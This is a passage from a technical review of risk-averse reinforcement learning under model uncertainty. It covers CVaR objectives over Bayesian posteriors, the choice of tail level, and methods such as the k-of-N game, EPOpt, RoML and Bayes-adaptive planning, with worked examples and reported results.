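| α = 1 | 50.16 | 21.46 | 5.56 |
| α = 0.2 | 38.33 | 27.76 | 18.91 |
| α = 0.03 | 29.56 | 25.41 | 23.51 |

Each setting does best on its own measure. Lowering α from 1 to 0.2 reduces mean return by 11.8 and raises the average of the worst 3% by 13.4. Lowering it further to 0.03 reduces mean return by another 8.8 and raises the average of the worst 3% by only 4.6 more. On this task, the first reduction in α gives much more protection than the second for each unit of mean return lost.

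In a second task, the agent started with 10 units of money and could bet in six rounds, with an unknown probability of winning that averaged 10/11 under the prior. At α = 1 it finished with 59.4 on average, but with nothing in the worst 3% of episodes. At α = 0.2 it averaged 46.8. At α = 0.03 it averaged 10.00, so it had practically stopped betting. Whether that is sensible depends on how bad losing the 10 units would be for the owner. The next section covers EPOpt's measurements at different tail levels, where the tail is taken over sampled simulators.

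### Keeping some weight on the mean

At small α, CVaR ignores almost everything the agent knows. Two policies with the same values in the worst tenth of the models are equal at α = 0.1, even if one of them is far better in the other nine tenths. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, warn that this can lead to absurdly cautious behaviour, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. They and Lobo and colleagues therefore maximise a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR:

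(1 − w) · E[V(π, M)] + w · CVaR_α(V(π, M)).

In the reweighting form, pure CVaR can reduce a model's probability to zero. Lobo and colleagues show that the weighted sum instead keeps each model's probability between 1 − w and 1 − w + w/α times its posterior value. In the example with R, H and C, an agent with α = 0.1 and no weight on the mean chooses C. With w = 0.2, it acts as if the bad model had a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, and it chooses H.

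Brown and colleagues apply the weighted sum to agents that know the transition probabilities but not the rewards. In one problem, a machine passes through four states as it ages, and in each state the agent can replace parts, which is expensive, or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low expected cost but a small chance of a very high one, and this chance grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and set α to 0.01. With all the weight on the mean, the best policy never replaces parts. With all the weight on CVaR, it always replaces them in the oldest state and sometimes in the two states before that. Intermediate weights improved CVaR substantially while lowering expected return only slightly.

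A milder remedy is to add a tie-break. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, shows that several policies can share the highest CVaR and proposes choosing the one with the best mean. His algorithm is for a single known model, where the tail covers random outcomes rather than uncertainty about the model, but the same tie-break can also be used with a posterior over models.

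### A hedge against a wrong prior

The main argument for choosing α below 1 is that the agent's probabilities may be wrong. *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Sharma, Harrison and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a patient whose response to treatment depends on unobserved physiological parameters. The prior over these parameters may come from past patients or an expert's guess, and Sharma and colleagues consider it likely to be inaccurate either way.

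CVaR gives a precise guarantee against errors of limited size. Let P be the distribution that the agent uses and Q a better one that it does not know. Suppose that no model is more than 1/α times as probable under Q as under P. The ratio Q/P is then one of the weights that the reweighting form allows, and CVaR is the minimum over all such weights, so

E_Q[V(π, M)] ≥ CVaR_α(V(π, M)), with the CVaR taken under P.

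CVaR is therefore the policy's lowest expected performance under any distribution in this range. An agent that maximises CVaR gets the highest expected performance it can guarantee across the range. Sharma and colleagues describe this problem as a game in which an adversary first picks the least favourable distribution in the range, chance then draws a model from it, and the agent acts.

The guarantee covers expected performance under other reasonable beliefs, not performance in the true environment. Sharma and colleagues also argue that any belief is wrong because in reality all the probability lies on the one true model, but the range includes certainty about a model only if the agent gave that model a probability of at least α. With ten equally likely models and α = 0.2, certainty about the worst model would multiply its probability by 10, and the limit is 5. In the first ten-model example,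 CVaR was 1, but the policy's value in the worst model was 0.

New data can also magnify an error in the prior. Suppose the agent's prior gives the bad model a probability of 0.1 and a better prior would give it 0.2. The better prior gives no model more than twice the probability that the agent's prior does, so α = 0.5 covers the error. But the odds on the bad model are 1 to 9 under the agent's prior and 1 to 4 under the better one. After strong evidence for the good model, the posterior from the better prior gives the bad model almost 2.25 times the probability that the agent's posterior does, which is more than α = 0.5 covers. The agent may therefore lose the guarantee if it applies CVaR at the same level to its updated posterior, but it keeps the guarantee if it applies CVaR once, before the episode, to a complete plan for everything it might observe.

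Over-optimism, sometimes given as another reason for caution, is a reason to average over models properly but not to choose α below 1. A planner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated, which is called the "optimiser's curse". Lobo and colleagues show that averaging over the posterior already removes this bias if the prior is right. Given the data, the posterior mean of the chosen policy's value is what the policy will achieve on average, however the agent chose it. They tested this on a small problem with five states, three actions and 100 observed transitions. Planning with the observed frequencies gave returns consistently below the estimates. Planning in the average model helped slightly, and averaging the values over the posterior eliminated the gap. With some weight on CVaR, the true return is on average at least as high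 as the estimate.

### Repeated errors and averaged chance

The prior-error argument assumes that the agent should average over chance within each model. Luck cancels out over many runs in the same environment, as with policy B's coin flips, and Rigter gives the same reason. An error about the model, however, affects every run.

Policy R shows how large the difference is. Suppose first that each episode has a known probability of 0.1 of returning −20. The average return over 1,000 episodes is then close to normal, with mean 7 and standard deviation 9/√1000, or about 0.28. By the formula above, its CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 6.5. Now suppose instead that the environment has a probability of 0.1 of being bad, in which case every episode returns −20. The mean is still 7, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 is −20, whether the average is over one episode or 1,000.

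This argument is strongest for a policy that cannot change after deployment. If the agent can learn, a single episode of R reveals the bad model, and it can switch to C for the remaining 999 episodes. Compared with always playing C, this agent loses 24 once in the bad model and gains 6 in every episode in the good one. Even an agent that optimises only for the worst model would therefore lose very little by trying R first. Model errors deserve special caution mainly when feedback is slow, many copies run the same fixed policy, or the first failure is irreversible.

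### The expected-utility objection

Expected-utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, allows no special treatment of model uncertainty. The value of a compound lottery, one whose prizes are further lotteries, depends only on the overall probability of each final prize. Suppose two coins each pay 10 on heads and nothing on tails. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. On a single toss, each coin pays 10 with probability one half, so an expected-utility agent is indifferent between them. CVaR over models at α = 0.5 is 5 for the fair coin and 0 for the other, so an agent that maximises it would pay nearly 5 to swap the second coin for the first.

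The same objection applies to doubts about the prior. Suppose the agent finds it equally plausible that the bad model has a probability of 0.05 or 0.2. A Bayesian would average these to 0.125 and choose R, which is best when the probability is below 0.136. An agent that guards against the higher figure would choose H. On the Bayesian view, any doubt the agent can describe belongs in the prior, which leaves nothing for CVaR to correct.

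One reply is that a preference can have two stages. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) describes a decision-maker who computes an expected utility within each model, then applies a second function to these utilities before averaging across models. If the second function is concave, the decision-maker dislikes not knowing the model, in addition to any dislike of chance. The objective E[U(V(π, M))] from Eriksson and Dimitrakakis has this form. On this view, reducing compound lotteries is an assumption about preferences, and a person who prefers the fair coin has not made a mistake in probability.

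The reply is purely a matter of taste for a single toss, but it has a practical basis over a hundred tosses, because the fair coin pays about 500 and the other coin pays either 0 or 1,000. An expected-utility agent with a concave utility for the total would also prefer the fair coin. Expected utility therefore supports much of the case for caution about models, as long as the agent evaluates the total over all deployments.

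The two-stage reply justifies caution about models, but not CVaR in particular. Suppose only R and C are available and α = 0.4. R has a CVaR of 2.5 and C has 4, so the agent chooses C. Now add a third model with probability 0.6 in which both policies return 100, and scale the other two models' probabilities down to total 0.4. The worst 40% is now exactly the original problem, so each policy's CVaR equals its mean in that problem, which is 7 for R and 4 for C. The agent therefore switches to R because of a model in which the two policies do equally well.

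The independence axiom of expected utility rules out such reversals. The two-stage objective E[U(V(π, M))] also rules them out, because the third model adds the same amount to both sides. Yaari (1987) replaced this axiom in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*. His cautious agent leaves the payoffs unchanged and puts more probability weight on the worst ones, as CVaR does.

CVaR over models thus violates two assumptions of expected utility, reduction of compound lotteries and independence. CVaR over both models and chance violates only independence. A designer who wants to keep the independence axiom can apply a utility function to the model value, but then has to choose a whole function instead of one number and loses the simple bound over priors.

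### What no tail level protects against

CVaR only reweights models that the posterior already contains, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied by 1/α, however small α is. If the designers of the taxi's navigation system left out every model in which a bridge is closed, no tail level makes the taxi prepare for a closed bridge. Objective (a) also doesn't cover errors in the probabilities of chance events within a model. Sharma and colleagues assume that the agent knows these probabilities well.

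A planner that works with samples faces a stricter limit, because any model it did not draw has zero weight. With N equally weighted samples, lowering α below 1/N has no effect, since the tail is already the single worst sample. Brown and colleagues use 2,000 reward functions, so the tail at α = 0.01 contains 20 of them.

Lobo and colleagues encountered the problem in a simulator of tumour growth, where the agent decides each month whether to give chemotherapy. They trained on 100 sampled models and tested on 50 others. On the training models, more weight on CVaR improved the tail and more weight on the mean improved the mean, as expected. This pattern did not quite hold on the test models. At α = 0.1 the tail of the test set contained only five models, so evaluation noise may explain some of the difference.

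A good CVaR does not rule out bad outcomes. Policy H has a CVaR of 5.4 at α = 0.5 and still loses in the bad model. Brown and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safety.

### Choosing the level

No theory determines α. Brown and colleagues leave it to the user's tolerance for risk. They call levels between 0 and 0.1 typical for risk-sensitive applications and used 0.01 and 0.05 themselves. Lobo and colleagues call their parameters "domain specific". They used α = 0.3 with equal weight on the mean and CVaR to choose pesticides for a crop, and α = 0.1 to score the chemotherapy policies. Rigter and colleagues give no reason for their levels of 0.2 and 0.03. Under the normal approximation, the levels in these papers correspond to multipliers between 1.16 and 2.67, so the degree of caution can differ considerably.

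Designers can use the prior-error argument to choose α less arbitrarily. If they think their prior might understate the probability of a bad model by a factor of 5, but probably not by more, then α = 0.2 matches that judgement. The factor is still a guess, but people who know how the prior was chosen can at least discuss it.

Another way is to compute the best policy at many levels and choose after seeing the results. For a single known model, the algorithm of Chow and colleagues yields policies for all tail levels in one run, because it treats the level as part of the state. In the example with R, H and C, every level from 0.27 to 0.73 leads to the same policy, so the exact number hardly matters. Comparing policies also lets the person who bears the risk decide. Rigter suggests letting patients choose their treatment plan knowing its risks, since an aggressive plan may be best for most patients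 but harmful for a few.

The level can also change over time. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis suggest that an agent could vary its risk parameter in problems where it expects to resolve its uncertainty later.

Before choosing α, the designer has to decide what counts as a bad result. Brown and colleagues compared two definitions in a grid of white and red cells with unknown penalties, where the agent had seen one demonstration that stayed on white cells. When the tail was over the policy's own value, the most cautious policy took a short cut through a red cell, since the white cells on the longer route might also carry high penalties. When the tail was over the difference from the demonstrator's value, the most cautious policy avoided all red cells.

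The choice of baseline can even reverse the effect of α. Suppose R is the existing policy and the agent measures every policy by its difference from R. In the good model, H falls short of R by 3 and C falls short by 6, while R's difference from itself is always zero. R is then the best choice at every tail level, including the most cautious.

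## Training on the worst fraction of sampled models

After a designer chooses the tail level and defines what counts as a bad result, a program must find the policy with the highest CVaR. Ordinary dynamic programming does not work for CVaR over models, so many methods search for the policy directly. They sample models from the posterior, find the ones in which the current policy does worst, improve the policy on those, and repeat.

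### The k-of-N game

Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, turned this search into a game. Chance draws N models from the posterior. An adversary keeps the k models in which the agent's policy has the lowest value, and chance picks one of these with equal probability. The agent acts in that model without knowing which one it is. The agent maximises its expected return, so its best policy is the one with the highest expected average return over the k worst of the N sampled models.

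This objective resembles CVaR at α = k/N but is less cautious. Take a model at percentile γ, meaning that the policy does worse in a fraction γ of the posterior. If chance draws this model, it is among the k worst only if at most k − 1 of the other N − 1 draws are worse. The game therefore multiplies the model's posterior probability by

(N/k) · P(at most k − 1 of N − 1 draws are worse),

where each draw is worse with probability γ. This weight starts at N/k and declines smoothly. CVaR keeps the weight at N/k up to percentile k/N and then cuts it to zero. The ten-model example from the first section had a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.2. In the 1-of-5 game the same policy scores 2.44, and in the 10-of-50 game it scores 1.35. The score approaches CVaR as N grows with k/N fixed.

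To solve the game, Chen and Bowling used counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm for large games with hidden information such as poker. Each round, the program draws N new models, evaluates the current policy in each and picks one at random from the k where it did worst. It then calculates how much more each action at each decision point would have earned in the chosen model than the policy did. The program adds up these "regrets" over the rounds and gives more probability to actions with higher totals. The resulting policy can randomise, which sometimes raises CVaR over models, as with the coin toss between two actions.

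The method only needs to be able to sample from the posterior, whatever its shape. Let |A| be the number of actions, |I| the number of decision points, H the horizon and Δ the range of the one-step reward. Chen and Bowling proved that after

T = (1 + 2/√p)² · 16H²Δ²|I|²|A| / (p²e²)

rounds, the policy from a randomly chosen round is within e of the best possible score with probability at least 1 − p.

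How useful this is depends on |I|, the number of decision points. If only the rewards are uncertain and the agent does not see them while acting, the past contains no information about the model, so the policy needs one rule per state and time step. If the transitions are uncertain, the best policy depends on the whole history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. With nine states, three actions and a horizon of 3, there are 27 decision points in the first case and 6,813 in the second. At a horizon of 10, the second case has about 7 × 10¹³. Chen and Bowling therefore recommend the method for short problems, such as medical treatments with two or three stages.

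A second theorem covers every criterion that gives a lower percentile at least as much weight as any higher one, subject to a mild smoothness condition. For these criteria, a program can approximate the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. If the transitions are uncertain, this result holds only for a fixed horizon, so it does not conflict with the NP-hardness of optimizing the plain average over models. The theorem covers CVaR but not VaR, which puts all its weight on one percentile and none on the worse ones. Optimizing VaR is NP-hard even for a small fixed horizon.

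Chen and Bowling tested the method on a simplified diabetes problem in which a patient chooses an insulin dose at each of three meals. The patient's unknown sensitivity to insulin affects the transition probabilities in all states at once, so methods that treat each state's uncertainty as independent do not apply. Chen and Bowling compared policies on more than 10,000 sampled models. The 1-of-1 policy, which maximises the plain average over models, beat the policy planned for the average model at almost every percentile. The 10-of-50 policy did worse than the 1-of-5 policy in the better models but slightly better in the worst fifth, as expected from their different weights.

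*Learning to Be Cautious* (2025) combines the k-of-N game with an ensemble of neural networks that represents model uncertainty. Its tasks range from single decisions with an obvious cautious action to driving in a grid world, where caution requires planning several steps ahead.

### How EPOpt trains a policy

For a robot with continuous positions and velocities, a program cannot list the decision points. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, applied the same idea to neural-network policies for simulated robots with uncertain mass, friction and other physical properties. Each setting of these parameters is one model. EPOpt repeats five steps:

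1. Draw N sets of parameters from the current distribution over models.
2. Run the current policy for one episode in each of the N simulators.
3. Find the quantile of the N returns at the chosen tail level. (EPOpt's symbol for this level is ε, which corresponds to α here.)
4. Keep the episodes with returns at or below this quantile and discard the rest.
5. Update the policy on the kept episodes, with one step of an ordinary policy-gradient method.

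Rajeswaran and colleagues used N = 240, so each update at α = 0.1 relied on 24 episodes. Discarding the other 216 makes the updates noisier, as discussed in a later section.

The threshold form of CVaR gives the correct direction for step 5. At the best threshold x, which is VaR, a small change in x has no first-order effect, so only the change in the expected shortfall matters. This gives

∇CVaR_α(G) = (1/α) · E[ (G − x) · 1{G ≤ x} · ∇log P(τ) ].

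Here 1{G ≤ x} equals 1 for kept episodes and 0 for the others, and ∇log P(τ) is the change in the policy's parameters that makes episode τ more likely. Since G − x is never positive for a kept episode, the exact gradient makes bad episodes less likely but never reinforces good ones. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that training at a small α from the start was unstable, and thought that penalising poor episodes restricts the exploration needed to find good ones. When they compared values of α, they therefore used α = 1 for the first 100 iterations, so that the policy learned from all episodes, and the chosen value for the next 100.

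Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline b, an estimate of the expected return, from G to reduce noise. At α = 1 the baseline does not change the average direction of the update. With a tail over episodes it does, as Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023) explain in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, because a change of policy also changes how many episodes fall below x. Only b = x gives the right gradient. Any other baseline adds the term

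((x − b)/α) · ∇P(G ≤ x),

which pushes the policy towards more bad episodes if b is below x. With no baseline at all and mostly positive returns, the update treats the kept episodes as successes and reinforces them. This probably explains why performance in EPOpt fell quickly without a baseline once α dropped from 1 to 0.1.

EPOpt fits its baseline to the kept episodes only, which reduces the error but does not remove it. Suppose α = 0.1, one episode in twenty returns −10, another one in twenty returns 0, and the rest return 5. VaR is then 0, so the correct update makes the episodes with −10 less likely and gives no weight to those with 0. The kept episodes have an average return of −5. Using this average as the baseline makes the episodes with 0 more likely, even though nine in ten episodes do better.

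### Unlucky episodes in the tail

Step 4 ranks the returns of single episodes, so the tail can include an unlucky episode in a good model and leave out a lucky one in a bad model. EPOpt's training is therefore closer to CVaR over both models and chance (c) than to its stated objective, CVaR over models (a).

At α = 0.5, EPOpt would favour policy A over policy B from the earlier comparison of objectives, although B has the higher CVaR over models. Running several episodes in each simulator and ranking the simulators by average return would bring the selection of the worst fraction closer to (a), but would require more simulation.

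In the EPOpt experiments, the difference was probably small by the end of training. Test returns within one model varied only because of different starting conditions, and for the policy trained at α = 0.1, their 10th percentile was almost the same as their mean. The difference may have been larger early in training, because the policy explores by adding random noise to its actions, and an unlucky sequence of actions can make a robot fall over in any model.

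### The hopper experiment

The main test used the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and for staying upright. Rajeswaran and colleagues varied the torso mass, ground friction, joint inertia and damping in the foot joint. The mass, for example, followed a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, truncated to the range 3 to 9. They trained each policy for 200 iterations of 240 episodes and tested it on a grid of parameter values. For comparison, they trained a "maximum-likelihood" policy on a single simulator with average parameters.

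| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-likelihood model | 1710 | 1140 | 352 | 414 | 1323 |
| α = 1 | 3224 | 1060 | 1198 | 1354 | 3461 |
| α = 0.5 | 3122 | 1009 | 984 | 1196 | 3430 |
| α = 0.2 | 3097 | 665 | 1527 | 1833 | 3362 |
| α = 0.1 | 3063 | 579 | 1618 | 2848 | 3286 |
| α = 0.05 | 2889 | 502 | 1662 | 2633 | 2939 |

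Most of the gain in mean return came from training on many models, which nearly doubled the mean at α = 1. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 reduced the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile of returns.

The policy trained at α = 0.05, the tightest setting, had a lower mean, median and 10th percentile than the policy trained at α = 0.1, and its 5th percentile was only 44 points higher. This is partly expected, because CVaR at 0.05 ignores everything above the worst 5%. Each update also used only 12 episodes. α = 0.1 was the better choice for a designer who wanted good performance in the worst 10% of cases.

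The table's percentiles are computed over a grid of parameters rather than the distribution over models used in training, so extreme combinations of parameters count as much as typical ones. The table also has no error bars. The drop in the 10th percentile from 1354 at α = 1 to 1196 at α = 0.5 suggests that smaller differences between neighbouring settings may be noise. The improvement between α = 1 and α = 0.1 is much larger than this drop.

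### An unmodelled mass, and learning from real episodes

No tail level gives weight to a model that the designers left out. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested such a case by fixing the torso mass at 6 in every training simulator, varying the other three parameters, and then testing the policy with other masses. The policy trained at α = 0.1 still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied in training. Training with varied friction and damping evidently also helps a policy cope with some changes in mass, but the CVaR objective does not guarantee this. They compared the policy with one trained on a single model, so the experiment does not show whether training on the tail helped more than training on all the sampled models (α = 1) would have.

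EPOpt can also update its distribution over models with data from the real environment. The program draws candidate models Mᵢ from a sampling distribution S and gives each one a weight based on the observed history h:

wᵢ ∝ P(h | Mᵢ) · P(Mᵢ) / S(Mᵢ).

The ratio P/S corrects for drawing the candidates from S instead of the prior P. The program fits a normal distribution to the weighted candidates and trains the next policy on draws from it. This distribution approximates the Bayesian posterior, so the next round of training approximately optimizes CVaR over that posterior.

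To test this, Rajeswaran and colleagues gave the hopper a mass and friction that were very improbable under the initial distribution. After 5 episodes there, the policy's return exceeded 2,500, which roughly means that it hopped through the whole episode without falling. After 11 episodes the policy was good, and they estimated that a learner without a simulator would need more than 20,000 episodes to do as well. The "real" environment was itself a simulator with hidden parameters, so the experiment left out other differences between a simulator and a physical robot. They also warn that the sampling takes a lot of computation with many parameters and works poorly if the true model has a very low prior probability.

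### What a policy loses if it cannot identify its model

The EPOpt policy takes only the robot's current state as input. It does not receive the simulator's parameters and has no memory of past states from which to infer them, so the same way of moving has to be acceptable in all the models.

Policies R, H and C from the previous section show how much return an agent can lose by using a fixed policy instead of adapting to its model. The good model has probability 0.9 and the bad one 0.1. At α = 0.2 the best fixed policy is C, which returns 4 in both models, so its mean and CVaR are both 4. An agent that recognised its model immediately could play R in the good model and C in the bad one, returning 10 and 4. Its mean would be 9.4 and its CVaR at 0.2 would be 7. If recognising the model reduced its return by 2 in each model, its CVaR would still be 5. For α of 0.1 or less, though, this slower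 agent would do worse than C, because it would earn only 2 in the bad model.

*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) reviews robot controllers that receive an estimate of the simulator's parameters as they act. The next section covers planners that infer the model during the episode and plan for what they may learn.

### Choosing among finished policies

An agent can also generate many candidate policies by any method and use the tail only to choose between them, rather than to train them. Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel (2021) developed this approach in *Exploitation vs Caution* for offline learning, where the agent has a fixed set of data and cannot collect more before deployment. They generate candidates by solving several MDPs with different transition probabilities and discount factors. They vary the discount factor because, when data are scarce, planning with a lower one than the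 true objective's can give better policies. They then use a risk measure over the posterior to select one candidate.

The code published with *Exploitation vs Caution* can rank candidates by VaR, CVaR or an optimistic quantile, and includes three small environments: a ring, a chain and a frozen lake. Angelotti and colleagues report that their method was more robust in their tests than MOPO and MOReL, which learn a model from the data and penalise or avoid regions where it is unreliable.

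Selection avoids the biased gradients and unstable training of EPOpt. A program can also calculate a fixed candidate's value in each sampled model, so the tail contains bad models rather than unlucky episodes. But the result can only be as good as the best candidate. R is the best policy in the good model and C is the best in the bad one, so solving each model separately produces R and C but not H. At α = 0.5, R and C both have a CVaR of 4 and H has 5.4, so selection misses the best policy. For small problems, the published code can search the full set of policies.

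Another limit is that this method and several similar ones consider only deterministic policies, as *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2024) points out. In that paper's experiments on single-decision problems, randomising between actions hedged against model uncertainty and considerably reduced regret.

Selection does not always need a model of the environment. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) estimates a posterior directly over each candidate's value, then optimises whichever selection measure the user prefers, which could be a CVaR. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2026) use a posterior over the dynamics to choose a learning algorithm's settings without trying them in the real environment. They aim to estimate reliably how the policy will perform, not to achieve good performance in the tail.

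### CVaR over tasks in meta-reinforcement learning

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Each task is an MDP that the agent has to identify from its history, so a task corresponds to an environment model. Greenberg and colleagues apply CVaR over tasks to the expected return in each one, which is objective (a) for a policy that can adapt.

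They proved that ranking tasks instead of episodes removes the problem with the baseline. In the notation used here, the gradient is

(1/α) · E[ (G − b) · 1{V(π, M) ≤ x} · ∇log P(τ) ],

where x is now the VaR of the model value. Once a model is in the tail, all its episodes count, including the lucky ones. Averaged over all the episodes in a model, ∇log P(τ) is zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline therefore has no effect on the average gradient, and any standard policy-gradient method can use its own. The tail still changes as the policy improves, but the probability of each model does not depend on the policy.

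Applying this result requires identifying which models are in the tail. Greenberg and colleagues' algorithm, CVaR-ML, runs M trials in each sampled task and keeps the tasks with the lowest average returns. In their experiments they set M = 1, so CVaR-ML ranks each task by a single noisy return, much as EPOpt does, and the proof no longer covers it exactly.

CVaR-ML succeeded on a navigation problem in which the agent can take a short bridge or a longer path. Rain makes the bridge slippery, and the agent does not know how hard it is raining. A standard meta-learner took the bridge and occasionally fell off. CVaR-ML, with α = 0.01, learned to take the longer path. But it consistently failed to learn on tasks with a simulated running robot (HalfCheetah). Greenberg and colleagues suggest that it had too little data per update. It may also have struggled because it trains on only the worst fraction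 from the first iteration, without EPOpt's initial phase at α = 1.

The second algorithm, RoML, samples difficult tasks more often and trains on every trial, so it discards no data. In all 18 experiments with two existing meta-learners at α = 0.05, RoML had a better average over the worst 5% of test tasks than the meta-learner it was built on. Its overall mean was slightly better in five of them.

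The size of the gain varied. On HalfCheetah with varying body mass, RoML raised the average of the worst 5% from 1072 to 1259, while CVaR-ML scored 38. In one of the versions with ten varying parameters, RoML raised this average from 988 to 999, a gain smaller than the standard deviation between training runs. RoML also requires a designer who can choose the training tasks and knows their distribution, which is usually the case in a simulator.

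Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-sensitive Policy Optimization for MDPs with General Loss Functions*, also use a policy gradient for a coherent risk measure over the posterior, based on the measure's dual representation. For CVaR, this is the reweighting form. The method finds the least favourable weights for the current policy and improves the policy's average performance under those weights.

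### Simulator randomisation in 2025 and 2026

EPOpt's experiments date from 2016 and used small neural networks and no physical robot. With α = 1, EPOpt corresponds to what roboticists now call domain randomisation, in which the simulator's parameters vary between episodes so that the policy also works on the real machine. Several recent papers still define the objective as the average over simulators, including *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the overview *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) and *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

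Training for average performance across sampled models can substantially improve the mean score. In *GzDRL* (2026), a quadrotor had to balance an inverted pendulum while its mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 test episodes, a policy trained with fixed parameters averaged 440, while one trained with varying parameters averaged 643. The standard deviation also rose, from 176 to 232. We can't tell from the mean and standard deviation alone whether the worst episodes improved.

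Some methods give difficult simulators more influence without training only on the worst fraction. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) explains that automatic domain randomisation adjusts the range of each parameter according to how well the policy does at the edges of that range. The survey also describes SimOpt, which uses runs on the real robot to calibrate the distribution over simulators, much as EPOpt's reweighting does. The range matters even more for a method that trains on the worst fraction. If the designers include an implausible simulator in which every policy does badly, it takes up part of that fraction and leaves less room for the difficult cases that a better policy could handle.

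*SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which averaging over simulators leads to an unsafe policy, even though every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality. One action earns more reward and stays within the safety budget in simulation but exceeds the budget in the real environment. Because this result holds for every distribution over the simulators, including one that puts all the probability on a single simulator, the action must look safe in each of them. Applying CVaR to the safety cost would therefore not rule it out at any tail level.

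## Planning that learns as it acts, judged by its worst outcomes

A policy that infers its model during the episode can often do better than a fixed one, but gathering the information sacrifices some return, and that loss may occur in the worst cases. To weigh the benefit against the loss, a planner has to predict what it will know at each later step. The standard tool for this is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, a decision problem whose state includes the agent's current posterior. Rigter and colleagues apply static CVaR to this MDP, meaning that they apply CVaR once, to the return of the whole episode.

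### One known problem in place of many uncertain ones

The construction has three parts, and it assumes known rewards and unknown transition probabilities. First, the state becomes a pair (s, h) of the ordinary state and the history so far. Together with the prior, the history fixes the posterior, so the pair contains everything the agent knows. Second, the posterior average takes the place of the unknown transition probability:

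T⁺((s, h), a, (s′, h′)) = E[T(s, a, s′) | h],

where h′ is h followed by a and s′. Third, the rewards stay as they were, and the episode starts in s₀ with an empty history.

In the taxi example, the prior for the main road had Dirichlet counts (1, 1, 1), so the probability that traffic is moving on the first trip is 1/3. If it is, the counts become (2, 1, 1), and the probability for the second trip is 1/2. The probability of two good trips in a row is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, which equals the average of θ₁² over all the models. A planner that used the average model throughout would get 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which is too low. More generally, multiplying the transition probabilities of the Bayes-adaptive MDP along any history gives that history's probability averaged over the models, because the denominators from Bayes' rule cancel.

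The Bayes-adaptive MDP thus has the same distribution of returns as drawing a model and running one episode in it. It is also a fully known MDP, because its transition probabilities include the uncertainty about the model. The CVaR of its return is therefore taken over both models and chance, which is objective (c). In an ordinary MDP, the policy with the best static CVaR may have to remember the history, but the state of a Bayes-adaptive MDP already includes it.

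The drawback of planning this way is the size of the problem. With four actions and three possible outcomes for each, there are up to 12 continuations per step, and so up to about 6 × 10¹⁰ histories over ten steps.

### How an adversary divides its budget

Proposition 1 of Rigter and colleagues describes the same CVaR as the lowest expected return that an adversary can cause. The adversary multiplies the prior probability of each model M by a factor δ(M), and the probability of each transition within M by a factor ξ_M. All the altered probabilities must still add up to 1, and along every possible history

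δ(M) · ξ_M(s₀, a₀, s₁) · ξ_M(s₁, a₁, s₂) · … ≤ 1/α.

At α = 0.1 the limit is 10. If the adversary triples the probability of a bad model, it has a factor of 10/3, or about 3.33, left for all the transitions along any one history in that model. It could double the probability of one bad transition and multiply that of another by 1.67, or multiply three of them by 1.49 each, but it cannot make the worst happen at every step. In a model whose probability it has not changed, it has the full factor of 10.

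One half of the proof shows that the adversary can do no more than the reweighting form of CVaR allows. A history's probability is an average over models, and the adversary multiplies each term of this average by at most 1/α, so the history becomes at most 1/α times as likely. The other half must show that the adversary can produce every reweighting that CVaR allows, which requires the factor for a transition to depend on what happened before it. The proposition's notation gives each transition a single factor, which can make the adversary too weak. Suppose a traffic jam clears each minute with a known probability of one half, and the taxi's return is 2 if it clears in the first minute, 1 if it clears in the second and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5, CVaR is 0.5. The adversary reaches this by making the jam certain to last through the first minute and leaving the second minute alone. If it had to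 use one factor for both minutes, the factor could be at most √2, and the expected return would not fall below about 0.79.

### A game with a running budget

Choosing factors for infinitely many models at once is impractical. Proposition 2 therefore moves the adversary into the Bayes-adaptive MDP, where changing one averaged transition probability stands for changes to both the posterior and the models. The state gains a number y, which starts at α and records the remaining budget. Each step of the game has four parts:

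1. The agent sees (s, h, y), chooses an action a and receives the reward.
2. The adversary gives every possible next state s′ a factor ξ(s′) between 0 and 1/y. Weighted by T⁺, the factors must average 1.
3. Chance draws s′ with probability ξ(s′) · T⁺.
4. The budget variable changes from y to y · ξ(s′).

Chow and colleagues had introduced this device for a single known MDP. The number y acts as the tail level for the rest of the episode. Suppose that α = 0.2, that the first observation reveals the model, and that the bad model has a probability of 0.1. The adversary can multiply this probability by 5. If the bad model is revealed, y therefore rises to 1 and the agent maximises the plain mean for the rest of the episode. All of the bad model's outcomes lie in the worst fifth of cases, so only their average affects CVaR. If the good model is revealed, the factor is 0.5/0.9, so y falls to about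 0.11 and the agent becomes more cautious. An agent that reset y to 0.2 after every observation would be following something closer to the nested criterion of the next section.

### The tree search

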